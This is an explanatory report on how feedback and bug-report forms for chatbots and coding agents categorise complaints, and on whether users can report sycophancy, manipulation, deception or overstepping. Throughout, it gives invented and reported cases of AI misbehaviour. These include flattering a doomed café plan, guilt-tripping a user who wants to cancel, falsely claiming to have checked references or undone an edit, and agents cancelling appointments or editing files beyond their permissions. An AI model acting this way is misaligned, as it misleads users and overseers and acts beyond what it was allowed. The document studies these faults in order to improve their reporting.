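# Chatbot feedback categories and whether they let users name misalignment

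## How a thumbs-down form works

Most chatbots and AI assistants put thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons next to each response. Clicking the thumbs-down usually opens a short form with a few reasons to choose from, such as "inaccurate" or "offensive", and a field for comments. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study by academic researchers and eBay, covered 40 products with generative AI features. As of March 2025, 32 of them had a feedback mechanism.

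The reasons listed on these forms mostly describe answers that are wrong, irrelevant or badly written. AI safety researchers also worry about misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues something other than what its users or developers intend. Sycophancy, manipulation, deception and overstepping are four kinds of misalignment that can turn up in everyday use. Can users name these behaviours on the forms, and if not, what is missing from the developer's totals?

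### One complaint from start to finish

In an invented example, Maria wants to open a café in a village of 900 people and pastes her business plan into a chatbot. The plan assumes 400 customers a day. The chatbot calls it visionary, praises her courage and suggests that she sign the lease soon. A week later her brother, an accountant, questions the estimate of 400 customers, and Maria goes back to the conversation to complain.

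The user starts by clicking the thumb, which is not always the obvious choice. Frik and colleagues had 13 eBay users try a prototype form on imagined problems. The participants readily used the thumbs when a response was unhelpful or irrelevant. When the problem seemed more serious, some skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for another way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs were only a vote. They also disagreed about whether a thumb applied to the latest output or the whole feature.

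The data sent when Maria clicks depends on the product. As of January 2026, Microsoft collects only the thumb rating in Microsoft 365 Copilot until the user presses Submit. Cloudscape's design guide *Generative AI feedback* advises letting users dismiss the feedback dialogue without filling it in. Developers therefore receive some complaints as a thumbs-down with no further detail.

If Maria continues, she sees the thumbs-down form itself. Each ready-made reason on the form is a preset, and the presets, including any "Other", make up the category list. Some lists accept one choice and some accept several; Cloudscape recommends radio buttons for a single choice and checkboxes for more. MobileAction's *Give feedback on responses*, a software vendor's help page from September 2026, describes a single-choice list of six presets. Sophos' *Give feedback*, from a security company, describes a form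 that accepts several tags.

Maria has two complaints, the numbers and the gushing tone, and a single-choice list makes her drop one of them. She can pick both on a multiple-choice list, if she realises that it allows this. Frik and colleagues found that most participants who saw presets as rounded buttons either weren't sure they could pick more than one or wrongly assumed they couldn't, and that checkboxes only partly fixed this. Presets also overlap. Participants who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate", and a single-choice list would have recorded the complaint under only one of them. Some of the existing forms that the researchers inspected required a choice, so users whose problem wasn't listed had to pick something that didn't fit or give up.

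Below the presets there is usually a free-text box, where Maria can write that the chatbot flattered her into a bad decision. But when the box was labeled "Do you have any other feedback? (Optional)", some participants thought it was only for problems that the presets didn't cover, so a user who has already ticked "inaccurate" could reasonably think she is done.

Then she presses Submit, and her complaint becomes a record. Google Cloud's *Manage feedback using Python SDK or REST API* documents, as of July 2026, a service with which companies can collect ratings of AI agents that they run. An entry can hold:

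- identifiers for the session and for the message that the user rated
- the thumb
- any labels, which is where presets would go
- the text of the comment
- details such as a user ID and the place the feedback came from

A developer can filter these entries by session, user, thumb, label or date, but the documentation lists no filter for the text of the comment. One query can find every complaint labeled "inaccurate", but to find Maria's sentence about flattery, someone has to open the entry or build a separate search.

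Companies usually keep the rated conversation along with the rating. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, as it stood in June 2026, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years. Microsoft always collects the prompt and the response but asks permission to collect the chat history, so a report about a problem that built up over many messages may not include the earlier ones.

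### The separate report flow

Many products have a second path for safety, legal or abuse complaints, here called a report flow, often with its own category list. The two paths can overlap. As of July 2026, ChatGPT's thumbs-down form includes a preset for safety or legal concerns, and OpenAI also runs a web form for content that may violate its terms of use or the law. The paths are more separate in Gemini. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, as of April 2026, describes one list of reasons that opens from the thumb and another that opens from a "Report legal issue" menu command.

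Frik and colleagues found that flows for reporting legal issues had more steps and branches, and far more text to read, than ordinary feedback. Participants in their tests also doubted that they or other users could judge whether something was a legal, copyright or privacy violation.

None of this helps Maria much, because calling a weak café plan visionary isn't illegal and is unlikely to violate any terms of use. Users who think such a problem is too serious for a thumbs-down may try the report flow and find that none of its options fit either.

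### Four behaviours and the presets a user might pick

As of June 2026, Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, the reference for a programming interface behind search and assistant products, gives a fixed set of nine reasons for negative feedback, plus "unspecified". Six are that the response is inaccurate, not relevant, "incomprehensive", offensive or unsafe, badly formatted, or badly cited. The other three are that a generated item called a canvas is missing, poor or impossible to export. The list does not include sycophancy, manipulation, deception or overstepping.

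**Sycophancy** is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Maria's café is an example. Sycophancy can go beyond flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Maria could file her complaint as inaccurate, because of the 400 customers, or under the formatting and style preset, because of the gushing. She could also give a thumbs-down without explaining it, which several of the eBay participants thought was enough when a response wasn't what they wanted. If her brother hadn't looked at the plan, she might have clicked thumbs-up.

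**Manipulation** is influencing a user by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. Suppose a man asks a companion chatbot how to cancel his subscription, and it replies that it will be all alone without him and that people who leave usually regret it when they next feel low. He could choose "not relevant", because the reply doesn't answer his question. "Offensive or unsafe" is perhaps closer, but the participants who saw the word "unsafe" in the eBay prototype thought mainly of physical danger. "Inaccurate" doesn't describe an appeal to guilt well.

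**Deception** means causing a user to believe something the system has grounds to know is false, including false claims about its own work. Suppose a student asks an assistant to check the 40 references in her thesis against the original articles. It opens six of them and tells her that it has checked all 40 and found no errors. If she finds out, the obvious preset to choose is "inaccurate", which is true but groups her complaint with honest mistakes, such as a wrong date. Frik and colleagues tried the word "misleading" in some versions of their prototype, and many participants thought it more important and more broadly applicable than "unrealistic". A preset with that word would describe what happened to the student more closely, although an honest mistake can also mislead.

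**Overstepping** means that an agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as a calendar or an email account, takes actions that the task or its permissions did not cover. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find an hour when four colleagues are free. It finds none, so it cancels someone's job interview, books the slot and sends the invitations. It then reports all this accurately, in a message that is relevant, polite and well formatted. The fault is in the agent's actions, but the presets on Google Cloud's list describe faults in its output. If a list had a preset for failing to follow instructions, the manager would probably choose it, which would put this complaint in the same category as one from a user who asked for a 200-word summary and got 300 words.

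In each of these cases, the user has to notice something first. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls failures "invisible" when the user does not catch or react to them. These conversations may end with the user thanking the AI. The student who never learns about the other 34 references won't submit feedback, whatever preset categories the form offers.

### What developers do with the ratings

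Developers use ratings in two ways, and the preset matters much more to one than to the other.

Developers can use thumbs ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's reward signals rate each response, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Thumbs can supply one of these signals. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew within days. A rated conversation can also become training material, even if the user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* as of August 2026. A signal built from thumbs requires only their direction, so Maria's click counts against the flattering response whether she ticked "inaccurate", "style" or nothing.

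Developers sometimes train on complaints of one particular kind. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) recount in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI combined feedback about non-factual ChatGPT responses with other labelled data to make GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than its predecessor. Someone had to pick out the complaints about facts, which a preset category makes easier, but OpenAI already knew by then which fault it wanted to fix.

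The other use is finding faults whose existence or extent the developer doesn't yet know. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it asked for feedback that would help it "uncover and understand novel risks". A thumbs-down alone is weak evidence for this purpose because it shows that someone was unhappy but not what they were unhappy about.

A developer can make up for that by investigating complaints one at a time. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system for AI agents in which a thumbs-down is enough to trigger a root-cause analysis of the session. The preset adds little there, because the analysis can start from the conversation. Presets are much more useful when a company has too many ratings to examine individually. The company can count how often users chose each preset over some period, then use these category counts to see which kind of complaint is growing and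 decide which team should deal with it. It can also use the counts to revise the form. Frik and colleagues recommend moving popular presets to the top and considering whether to reword or remove rare ones, except those about harm and bias.

Google Cloud's feedback record for Discovery Engine suits this kind of counting. It requires a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, makes the reasons and comment optional, and has a field for the version of the model that wrote the response. A developer who releases a new version can therefore compare how often users chose each preset reason before and after. If the new version invents more facts, the count for "inaccurate" should go up. No preset covers flattery, so if the new version flatters people more, the change may not appear at all, or may appear only as a few more complaints under "inaccurate" and style and some extra thumbs-down ratings with no reason attached.

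## The reasons chatbot forms offer

Frik and colleagues inspected a much wider range of products than Google Cloud's, mostly popular ones that had a free version, worked in English and clearly labelled their use of generative AI. In March 2025, 32 of these had a feedback mechanism. Ten were AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI. The other 22 were AI features in shops, search engines, social apps and similar products, including six from eBay.

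### What the 32 products had in common

The researchers recorded each feedback mechanism along 16 dimensions, such as where the user starts, whether the details are optional and whether the user can take a complaint back. They also noted every preset for negative feedback.

Every category list included problems with performance or quality, such as relevance, accuracy or tone. Only some had presets for harm, bias or offensive content. Some products put these presets below the top level, where they took more effort to find. Others had only one or two, which the researchers thought could lead users to under-report those problems. They also noted that if a form doesn't mention a concern, users may not realise that the company wants to hear about it. The same reasoning applies to flattery and manipulation.

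The researchers' coding sheet has separate questions on whether a list includes safety or harm, bias, and accuracy, and whether each is at the top level. It has no question about sycophancy, manipulation, deception or overstepping. The lack of a sycophancy question is a little odd, because the paper's introduction uses the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 to show why user feedback matters. The researchers copied down every option, so their notes would include any preset for these four behaviours, but their results don't mention one. That suggests such presets were rare or absent in March 2025, though readers can't confirm this because the paper doesn't print all the lists.

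The form that Frik and colleagues recommend has a similar gap. Their guidelines for negative feedback cover accuracy, relevance, bias and safety, technical failures, and legal or privacy concerns. They suggest six to eight presets with "Other" at the end, and allow for items that particularly interest a product team. The template has no preset for sycophancy, but a developer worried about it could add one without departing from the guidelines.

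The inspection also found that many of the products accepted feedback on a single text response, but very few accepted it on a whole chat. Suppose a woman sends a chatbot 30 messages about a quarrel with her sister, and it takes her side a little more each time. No single response is bad enough to complain about. If she later decides that the chatbot talked her into breaking off contact, she has to pick one response to rate, and the presets below it will be about that response.

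### Labels that experts found unclear

Frik and colleagues also asked 24 eBay staff to evaluate feedback mechanisms. The staff included product managers, designers, engineers and specialists in law and privacy. Each watched recordings of three products, one drawn at random from each of three groups: general AI tools (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI), shopping features from other companies, and eBay's own features. The evaluators rated 11 qualities, such as clear wording and ease of navigation, on a four-point scale and wrote down what was good and bad about each.

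One of the 11 qualities was whether the form invited feedback on ethical aspects of a response as well as its accuracy and relevance. The instructions gave bias, offensive content and "other harms" as examples. An evaluator could have counted manipulation among the other harms, but the instructions didn't prompt them to look for it.

The evaluators found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and thought some presets were too technical because they reflected the product team's point of view instead of the user's. The paper's examples of jargon include "text rendering", "UI bug" and "overactive refusal". All the evaluators worked for one e-commerce company, so other product teams may not share their opinions. But the evaluators design or advise on AI features for a living, so ordinary users are unlikely to find the labels any clearer.

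If a form added "sycophancy" as a preset for misalignment, many users would skip it, because the term is as much jargon as "overactive refusal". "Told me what I wanted to hear" is longer but needs no explanation.

At the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, Claude users could choose "overactive refusal" as a reason, meaning that the model had declined a harmless request. Unlike "inaccurate" or "badly formatted", which describe faults in the text, this category describes something the model did. Developers have therefore sometimes included behaviour in their category lists.

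The evaluators also thought that an "Other" option with no text box could make a company seem interested only in predictable answers. The lack of a text box would be a serious problem for reporting the four behaviours, because "Other" plus a sentence of explanation is often the most accurate report a user can make.

### ChatGPT's form from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI moved from open questions to fixed categories in its feedback form for ChatGPT. When it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it also opened a contest for the best feedback, which ran until the end of December. Under the rules in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), entrants described problematic outputs in a free-form questionnaire, and up to 20 of them could win $500 in API credits. Three employees judged the entries, giving equal weight to how well they helped OpenAI understand risks in ordinary use, their novelty or new insight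 into the system, and their ideas for gathering feedback from more people.

The rules listed "harmful or untruthful outputs" as examples of what to report, but entrants didn't have to fit their complaint into either group. Someone who noticed that ChatGPT abandoned correct answers under mild pressure could describe that, and might have scored well for novelty. But employees had to read every entry, which is manageable for a one-month contest and much harder for a product with millions of users.

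Cooper and Zafiroglu describe how, by May 2023, a thumbs-down in ChatGPT opened a text window with checkboxes that followed "helpful, honest, and harmless", a well-known summary of what developers want from an AI assistant. An honesty category suits reports of deception better than an accuracy category does, because people can be wrong and still be honest. Depending on how the honesty checkbox was worded, a user could have used it to report that ChatGPT had lied about its own work. Sycophancy is harder to place under a single heading, since flattery is unhelpful, somewhat dishonest and occasionally harmful.

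By May 2024, a set of feedback categories had replaced the open-text box. OpenAI also sometimes asked users to choose between two responses. Cooper and Zafiroglu think the whole sequence of changes narrowed what users could tell OpenAI, and they connect it to ChatGPT's growing number of users and increasing stability. Their explanation is plausible. A company that has just released a new kind of product wants to know what could go wrong, and a free-form questionnaire suits this. Once it has a good idea of the common faults, it wants to know how often each one occurs, and categories are better for that. But a new kind of fault can appear with any new model, including one released years after the product.

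The form has kept changing in smaller ways. A user in *ChatGPT-4 defaults to lazy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, pointed out that ChatGPT's list had at one point gained an option for a lazy model. TestingCatalog's *ICYMI*, an undated article from a site that follows unreleased features, describes a test in which ChatGPT showed a few feedback reasons inside the chat and put the full form behind a "More options" button, so users had to click again to see the other reasons. In another undated forum thread, *Suggestion for Improving Thumbs-Up/Thumbs-Down Feedback System*, users asked OpenAI to bring back separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons after it had combined them into one menu. One complained that the change turned one click into two.

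As of July 2026, a user who wants to report a ChatGPT response taps the thumbs-down, taps "Select an issue", chooses "Safety or Legal concern" and follows the prompts. These steps come from OpenAI's help page on content that may violate its terms of use or the law. Someone who felt manipulated by ChatGPT might choose this option because of the word "safety", but could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI wants such complaints there.

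OpenAI also has a web form, separate from the thumbs, for submitting examples where its models "did not meet your expectations". That wording is broad enough to cover all four behaviours, but the form is easy to miss because users have to leave the conversation and find it.

### What six chatbots offer now

The full current lists of preset reasons for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI are unconfirmed. Help pages explain how to open the forms but name very few of the reasons. A screenshot would help, but one might not be enough, because Frik and colleagues found that the categories or their order sometimes differed between a product's web and mobile versions.

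**ChatGPT.** The "Select an issue" step implies that there are presets besides "Safety or Legal concern", but OpenAI's help page doesn't name them.

Claude's feedback form has a dropdown menu for the type of issue and a text field labelled "What was unsatisfying about this response", according to Guideflow's *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*, a third-party guide last updated in March 2026. The guide doesn't list the menu's options. The text field's wording suits the four behaviours, since people can be dissatisfied with flattery or an unwanted action without first deciding what kind of fault it is. Anthropic recommends the thumbs-down for unhelpful responses in *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, a page about answers that look correct but are badly wrong.

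**Gemini.** As of April 2026, Google's help page names one reason, "Offensive / Unsafe", which also appears in an older version of the page. Workalizer's *Navigating Gemini's Safety Filters*, a vendor's blog post and therefore a weaker source, mentions an "Other" option in the Android app. Google encourages users to pick a reason because it makes the rating easier to understand. The reason matters more for users with school accounts, or with work accounts that include Gemini Advanced, because they can't add a comment. If no preset fits, they can only give a thumbs-down without a reason or pick something close. Signed-in users can also describe a general issue and attach a screenshot through "Report a problem" in Gemini's help menu.

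**Copilot.** As of January 2026, when users of Copilot in Microsoft 365 apps choose the thumbs-down, Microsoft asks them what went wrong. Its description of the form doesn't list any preset reasons. Workplace and school administrators can turn off the feedback feature.

**Meta AI.** Meta's *Building Generative AI Responsibly* (2023) mentions feedback on content that users find "offensive or inaccurate", but the form may use different words. A newer help page explains how to report a source or link that Meta AI used in a response. That could help users report a response that relies on a dubious website, but not one that flatters them.

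**Grok.** For xAI's chatbot, the evidence goes no further than Frik and colleagues' finding that it had a feedback mechanism in March 2025.

Some smaller companies publish more about their feedback forms. As of September 2026, the six presets for MobileAction's assistant cover wrong or partial answers, answers that miss the request, slowness and bugs, safety and legal problems, style, and "Other". The safety preset is worded the same as ChatGPT's, but the other five may not be. OpenRouter connects users to many companies' models, and the categories in its undated guide *Report Feedback* include slow responses, incoherent responses and factual errors. Both lists fit Frik and colleagues' finding that performance is always covered.

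### Presets that refer to a developer's own rules

A developer could cover several kinds of misalignment with one preset by referring to its published rules for the model. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and Anthropic uses the text in training. A preset such as "goes against Claude's constitution" would come close to the definition of misalignment, because it would let users report that the model had departed from what its developer intended.

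None of the presets confirmed for the six chatbots refers to a document of this kind. Claude's form is the most obvious place for such a preset. The options in its dropdown are unconfirmed, so it may already have one.

An obvious weakness of such a preset is that users would have to know the constitution exists and have some idea of what it says. Someone who has never heard of it would probably skip the option, while an enthusiast who has read it might report small departures that most people would ignore. The number of reports would therefore depend heavily on who reads Anthropic's publications. The reports could still be useful, because a developer may learn more from a few informed complaints than from many vague ones.

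### The lists compared

The table compares eight products. "Named" would mean a preset refers to the behaviour directly. "Nearest preset" gives the closest confirmed option, and "none" means nothing on a complete list comes close. "Unconfirmed" means too little of the list is known to tell. The table includes two products with complete lists, Google Cloud's Discovery Engine and MobileAction's assistant, for comparison. It leaves out the general options "Other" and "unspecified" because they could apply to anything.

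| Product | Date seen | Sycophancy | Manipulation | Deception | Overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | July 2026 | Unconfirmed | Nearest preset: "Safety or Legal concern" | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Claude | March 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini | April 2026 | Unconfirmed | Nearest preset: "Offensive / Unsafe" | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
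| Copilot in Microsoft 365 | January 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Grok | March 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Meta AI | March 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Google Cloud Discovery Engine | June 2026 | Nearest preset: inaccurate | Nearest preset: offensive or unsafe | Nearest preset: inaccurate | None |
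| MobileAction's assistant | September 2026 | Nearest preset: "Style or tone" | Nearest preset: "Safety or legal concern" | Nearest preset: "Incorrect or incomplete" | Nearest preset: "Not what I asked for" |

No cell in the table contains "named". This result is firm for the two complete lists. For the six chatbots, it means only that no confirmed preset names any of the behaviours, and one good screenshot could change a row.

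### Is the nearest preset close enough?

Someone could object that users don't need a preset called "deception" if they can choose "not factually correct", because lies are usually false. The student whose assistant claimed to have checked 40 references could accurately choose "not factually correct".

But the preset would group her complaint with honest mistakes, which may need a different fix. Better search or newer information could prevent a wrong date, but neither would stop an assistant from exaggerating how much work it has done.

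Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, for instance when someone asks how it was trained or how it cites sources. The page treats this as an example of hallucination, or presenting false information as fact, and asks users to report hallucinations and other inaccuracies with the thumbs-down. This classification is reasonable if the model has no information about how it was trained, but less satisfactory when the model has a record of its own actions and contradicts it.

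Some deception involves no false statement. Suppose a man asks a shopping assistant whether a used car has been in an accident. The assistant has opened a history report that lists two, but it replies, "The seller doesn't mention any accidents." The sentence is true, but he buys the car believing it has never been in an accident. "Not factually correct" would be the wrong reason for him to choose. "Incomplete" would be better, on lists that include it, but it would group his complaint with those about summaries that ended too early.

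A preset called "the AI lied" would have a different problem. Users often can't tell a lie from a mistake, because they see the response but usually not the information the system had. A preset could avoid the question of intent by describing something users can observe, such as "said it did something it didn't do". The student could choose that with confidence once she had seen that the assistant opened only six articles, but the car buyer couldn't, so the preset would cover only some cases of deception.

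"Harmful" also overlaps only partly with manipulation, because it describes a result, while manipulation is a way of influencing someone. If the man who wanted to cancel his subscription ignores the chatbot's appeal to guilt and cancels, he has little harm to report, although the chatbot tried to manipulate him. If the appeal works, he may keep paying and feel that he made his own decision. A chatbot can also manipulate people towards something good, for example by inventing a deadline to frighten someone into seeing a dentist.

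Some users would probably still choose "harmful", especially if the response upset them. The confirmed presets make this harder because "Offensive / Unsafe" and "Safety or Legal concern" are both narrower than "harmful", and a gentle message about how lonely the chatbot will be is not obviously offensive, unsafe or illegal. Frik and colleagues recommend "Inappropriate or harmful", which would suit this complaint better because people can call a message inappropriate without showing that it did damage. That category would also cover unexpected sexual images and dangerous advice, so someone would have to read the complaints to find the ones about guilt.

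Feedback forms often give users two categories that might cover sycophancy, accuracy and tone. Neither fits when the chatbot stays calm and the question is a matter of judgement. For example, a novelist might ask for criticism of her first chapter, and the chatbot says that the opening is slow. When she disagrees, it immediately decides that the slow opening is a strength. Its tone is fine, and a user wouldn't mark "the opening is slow" as factually incorrect. The fault is that it changed its opinion to please her, and nothing on MobileAction's list covers that except "Other".

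Of the four, overstepping has the best-matching preset. "Not what I asked for" is true of the agent that cancelled a job interview, and most users would find it easily, although it also covers trivial slips. Some lists have no such preset, and none of Google Cloud's nine reasons fits an action. Forms for coding agents deal with actions more often, so they are a better place to look for one.

### Report flows are mostly about people

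The separate report flows have longer lists of serious problems, and some of the terms could seem to cover misalignment. According to Google, people who use Gemini in its Workspace apps, such as Gmail and Docs, can report responses for spam, fraud or illegal content. Fraud is a form of deception, but here it most naturally means a scam, such as a phishing email, because Google's page on this option refers readers to abuse policies for Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat, which people use to send and share things with others. Someone whose assistant had falsely claimed to have checked a contract would be unlikely to call it fraud, and a moderator who received the report might look for a scammer instead.

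Other report flows have the same focus. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* covers conversations users have made public, and the reasons in the reporting dialogue include harmful or offensive content and sexual abuse. Meta's *Report a photo or video that violates your privacy* covers images other people have posted on Meta AI and Vibes, Meta's app for AI-generated videos. In a 2024 document on how it detects prohibited content from users, OpenAI lists harassment, self-harm, sexual content involving minors and violence among its categories. These problems are important, but the main question in each case is whether content should stay online, and removing a flattering response from a private chat would achieve very little.

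Mistral AI, which makes the chatbot Le Chat, explains how to report content in *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* Users first choose a category, such as harmful speech, violence, terrorism or non-consensual sexual imagery, or the closest one if they are unsure. They must then give the web address of the content and describe it. Someone whose complaint doesn't fit a category, such as one about manipulation, might choose "harmful speech" and explain the problem in the description. A reviewer who read the report could still understand it, but a count of reports by category would include it under harmful speech.

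## The reasons coding-agent forms offer

A coding agent is an AI system that works on software by editing files and running commands. As with the agent that cancelled a job interview, the fault can lie in an action, such as deleting a file, rather than in what it writes to the user.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a programmer who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as a coding agent, to patch a live web service without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the programmer objected, the agent falsely claimed to have undone the change. The edit was overstepping and the claim was deception, so this complaint needs two categories. The AI company would also want to know which file changed and what the agent had permission to do.

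### Claude Code's form for model behaviour

Users of coding agents often complain in public, many of them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss problems in numbered posts called issues. A company can offer a form for writing an issue, and GitHub converts the answers into ordinary text, according to its *About issue and pull request templates*. A published issue therefore shows which menu option the user picked, but not the other options.

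Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an issue form for model behaviour. As of early 2026, its fields included:

- "Type of Behavior Issue"
- what the user asked for, what Claude did and what the user expected
- which files were affected
- the permission mode
- whether the user can reproduce the problem, and how
- the impact
- the model, the software version and the relevant part of the conversation

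The full list of types is unconfirmed. One is "Claude ignored my instructions or configuration", but it isn't clear whether any other type names unrequested changes or false statements. A type for unrequested changes seems likely, because the form has a field for affected files and includes "High - Significant unwanted changes" as an answer under impact. No field is specifically about false statements, though users can describe them in the field about what Claude did.

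The permission mode helps show whether an action was overstepping. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains what Claude can do in each mode without asking first. If an agent deletes a folder in a mode that requires approval, either the user approved the command or the check failed. But approval doesn't always show that the user meant to allow the action, since Anthropic has found that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Someone could approve a long command without noticing that it deletes a folder, and the permission field would then make the deletion look authorised.

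### Issue 26533

A Claude Code user called marlvinvu filled in this form to report three problems in issue 26533, *Opus 4.6 ignores document instructions, repeats failed solutions, and fabricates misleading self-diagnosis*. The text of the issue comes from a site that mirrors GitHub pages.

The user gave Claude a reference document of about 800 lines and asked for an analysis using the method it described. The output didn't follow the method, even after the user told Claude four or five times to re-read the document, asking for honesty each time. When the user asked why, Claude answered that it was "lazy to think". It said that it had understood the document but wanted to finish quickly, and that its apparent re-reading was an attempt to look helpful. It then promised to work honestly and repeated a solution that had failed about four turns earlier.

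This is one person's account, written from memory. The user deleted the conversation in frustration and had no screenshots. In the issue, the user calls the confession unprompted, although it came in reply to a question. The user seems to mean that nobody had suggested laziness to Claude.

marlvinvu filed the report under "Claude ignored my instructions or configuration". That was a reasonable choice, because Claude did ignore the instructions, but the misleading self-diagnosis was what the user thought was new. The issue mentions three existing reports with similar symptoms and points out that none of them covers it. A count by type would add this report to the other complaints about ignored instructions, and nobody looking at the total would learn about the self-diagnosis.

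A count by impact would also be misleading. The user chose "High - Significant unwanted changes" but wrote under affected files that Claude hadn't wrongly modified any. The user probably chose "High" to convey that the problem was serious. A count of unrequested edits based on that answer would include a case in which the user reported none.

A preset for deception may not have been right either. The user thought Claude might really take shortcuts and be able to detect this, or might have invented the diagnosis. Language models can produce plausible explanations of their behaviour without knowing the cause, so the confession may have been false without Claude being able to tell. "Said it did something it didn't do" would suit the student whose assistant claimed to have checked 40 references, but here it fits only the apparent re-reading. "Gave a misleading explanation of its own behaviour"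 would be closer, but may be too specific for a short list.

Users also can't always tell whether the model or the software around it is at fault. Anthropic traced one set of complaints about forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices to a software bug. Once a session had been idle long enough, the bug discarded Claude's earlier reasoning at every step, so Claude remembered less and less about why it was doing what it was doing. Nothing connects that bug to issue 26533, but the repetition might look much the same to users. This is another reason for presets to describe what happened rather than why.

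### Codex

OpenAI's *Open source* page directs people to GitHub for bug reports and feature requests about Codex, its coding agent. In a copy of the Codex code from April 2026, the *CLI Bug* form has fields for the software version, subscription, model, computer and terminal, followed by text boxes for the problem, the steps to reproduce it, the expected behaviour and anything else. The *Other Bug* form has only the text boxes. Neither form has preset options for types of behaviour. Users can describe overstepping or deception in as much detail as they like, but both forms automatically label the issue "bug", so an invented test result gets the same label as a terminal crash.

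OpenAI's *Codex Bug* gives instructions for diagnosing these reports. The next step is to verify the problem against the code, ask for more information or explain why it isn't a bug. This works well for a crash, which should trace back to a faulty line of code, but less well for a false claim about a test, which may not.

Codex also has a feedback menu inside the tool, headed "How was this?". A code change titled *add(feedback): over-refusal / safety check* shows four of its options:

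- "bug", for crashes, error messages, hangs and broken behaviour
- "bad result", for output that was "off-target, incorrect, incomplete, or unhelpful"
- "good result"
- "other", which includes slowness

Two users whose agents deleted the wrong file could easily choose different reasons, one picking "bug" because the behaviour was broken and the other "bad result" because it was off-target.

The same change added a "safety check" option for reporting requests that Codex wrongly refused. A user might choose it to report that the agent had done something unsafe, then find that the text box is for describing what it refused. A safety option on a form for agents can therefore be meant for reporting excessive refusals rather than overstepping.

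The choice of category also affects what happens to the complaint. Another code change, *Improve feedback*, puts the category in the title of the record that reaches the developer, so the record of a complaint about a deleted file might begin with "Bad result". In November 2025, OpenAI's *fix: route feedback issue links by category* limited the link to the public bug form to users who chose "bug" or "bad result". Those who chose "good result" or "other" would get a thank-you message and a reference number instead. People often choose "other" because nothing else fits, and after this change they were no longer invited to write a fuller report.

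### Cursor and other tools

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, collects bug reports on its forum. As of July 2026, people were still using its form to report overstepping. In one report, *Agent hallucinated unrelated trading bot project (created files outside requested scope)*, a user had asked for work on an animation engine and got files for a trading bot.

The form has fields for where the bug appears, which model the user chose and whether the problem stops them from using Cursor. None of the confirmed fields is for specifying the kind of misbehaviour. The preset answers about whether Cursor is still usable include "Yes - Cursor is unusable" and "No - Cursor works, but with this issue". These are useful for reporting crashes but awkward for reporting overstepping, because an agent can edit the wrong files while the editor works perfectly.

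Two reports show how differently users can answer. In *Runs commands in Ask mode*, the agent ran commands in a mode where the user expected it to ask first, and the user answered "No". In *The agent in user mode edits files without accessing them*, the agent edited files although the user had turned off its editing access. That user answered "Yes" and, unprompted, added a severity rating in the text and described the problem as a "security/access control issue". The rating and description are much more informative than "unusable".

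Reports like these can still be effective without a preset reason. A Cursor employee reproduced the unauthorised edits and passed the problem to the team. In *Cursor CLI in ask mode made changes*, staff recognised a known issue and suggested phrasing requests as questions, such as "How would you add a copyright notice?", to make edits less likely. Without a preset reason, though, someone has to read each report and remember earlier ones.

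The *Bug report* form for OpenClaw, another AI agent, sorts reports a little more. Its types include regressions, crashes and a "behavior bug", meaning incorrect output or state without a crash. A missing file would count as incorrect state, but a wrong number on the screen would also be a behavior bug, so someone would have to read the reports to find the ones about the agent overstepping.

The categories in the feedback forms for Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent) and GitHub Copilot are unconfirmed. On Google's developer forum, people describe problems with agents in free-form posts. In *Agent deletes existing code while making small edits*, a user reports that the agent sometimes removed large, unrelated blocks of code when asked to add a few lines. In *Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool coined the term "Directory Drift" for an agent that read files or ran commands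 in the folders of unrelated projects. A Cursor user reported much the same fault under the title *Cursor IDE agent made changes outside of the open directory*. A search for either phrase would miss the other report, but a shared preset category would group them.

### The rating prompt in Claude Code

Claude Code sometimes shows the question "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic says that answering it records only the rating, not the conversation or other session data. Users may then see a separate request for permission to look at the transcript. Users can also send a report with the `/feedback` command.

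Agnost AI, a software vendor and therefore a weaker source, reports that the options are bad, fine and good, and that the prompt appears in 0.5% of sessions. One advantage of rating a whole agent session is that the user doesn't have to find the message where the fault occurred. But if an agent fixes a difficult bug and also deletes a colleague's unfinished work, the user might fairly rate the session "fine", and the rating alone wouldn't reveal the deletion.

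### Behaviour reports in a study of bugs

Public issues are useful to researchers as well as developers, so the categories can influence what researchers conclude, especially if they choose which issues to read by label.

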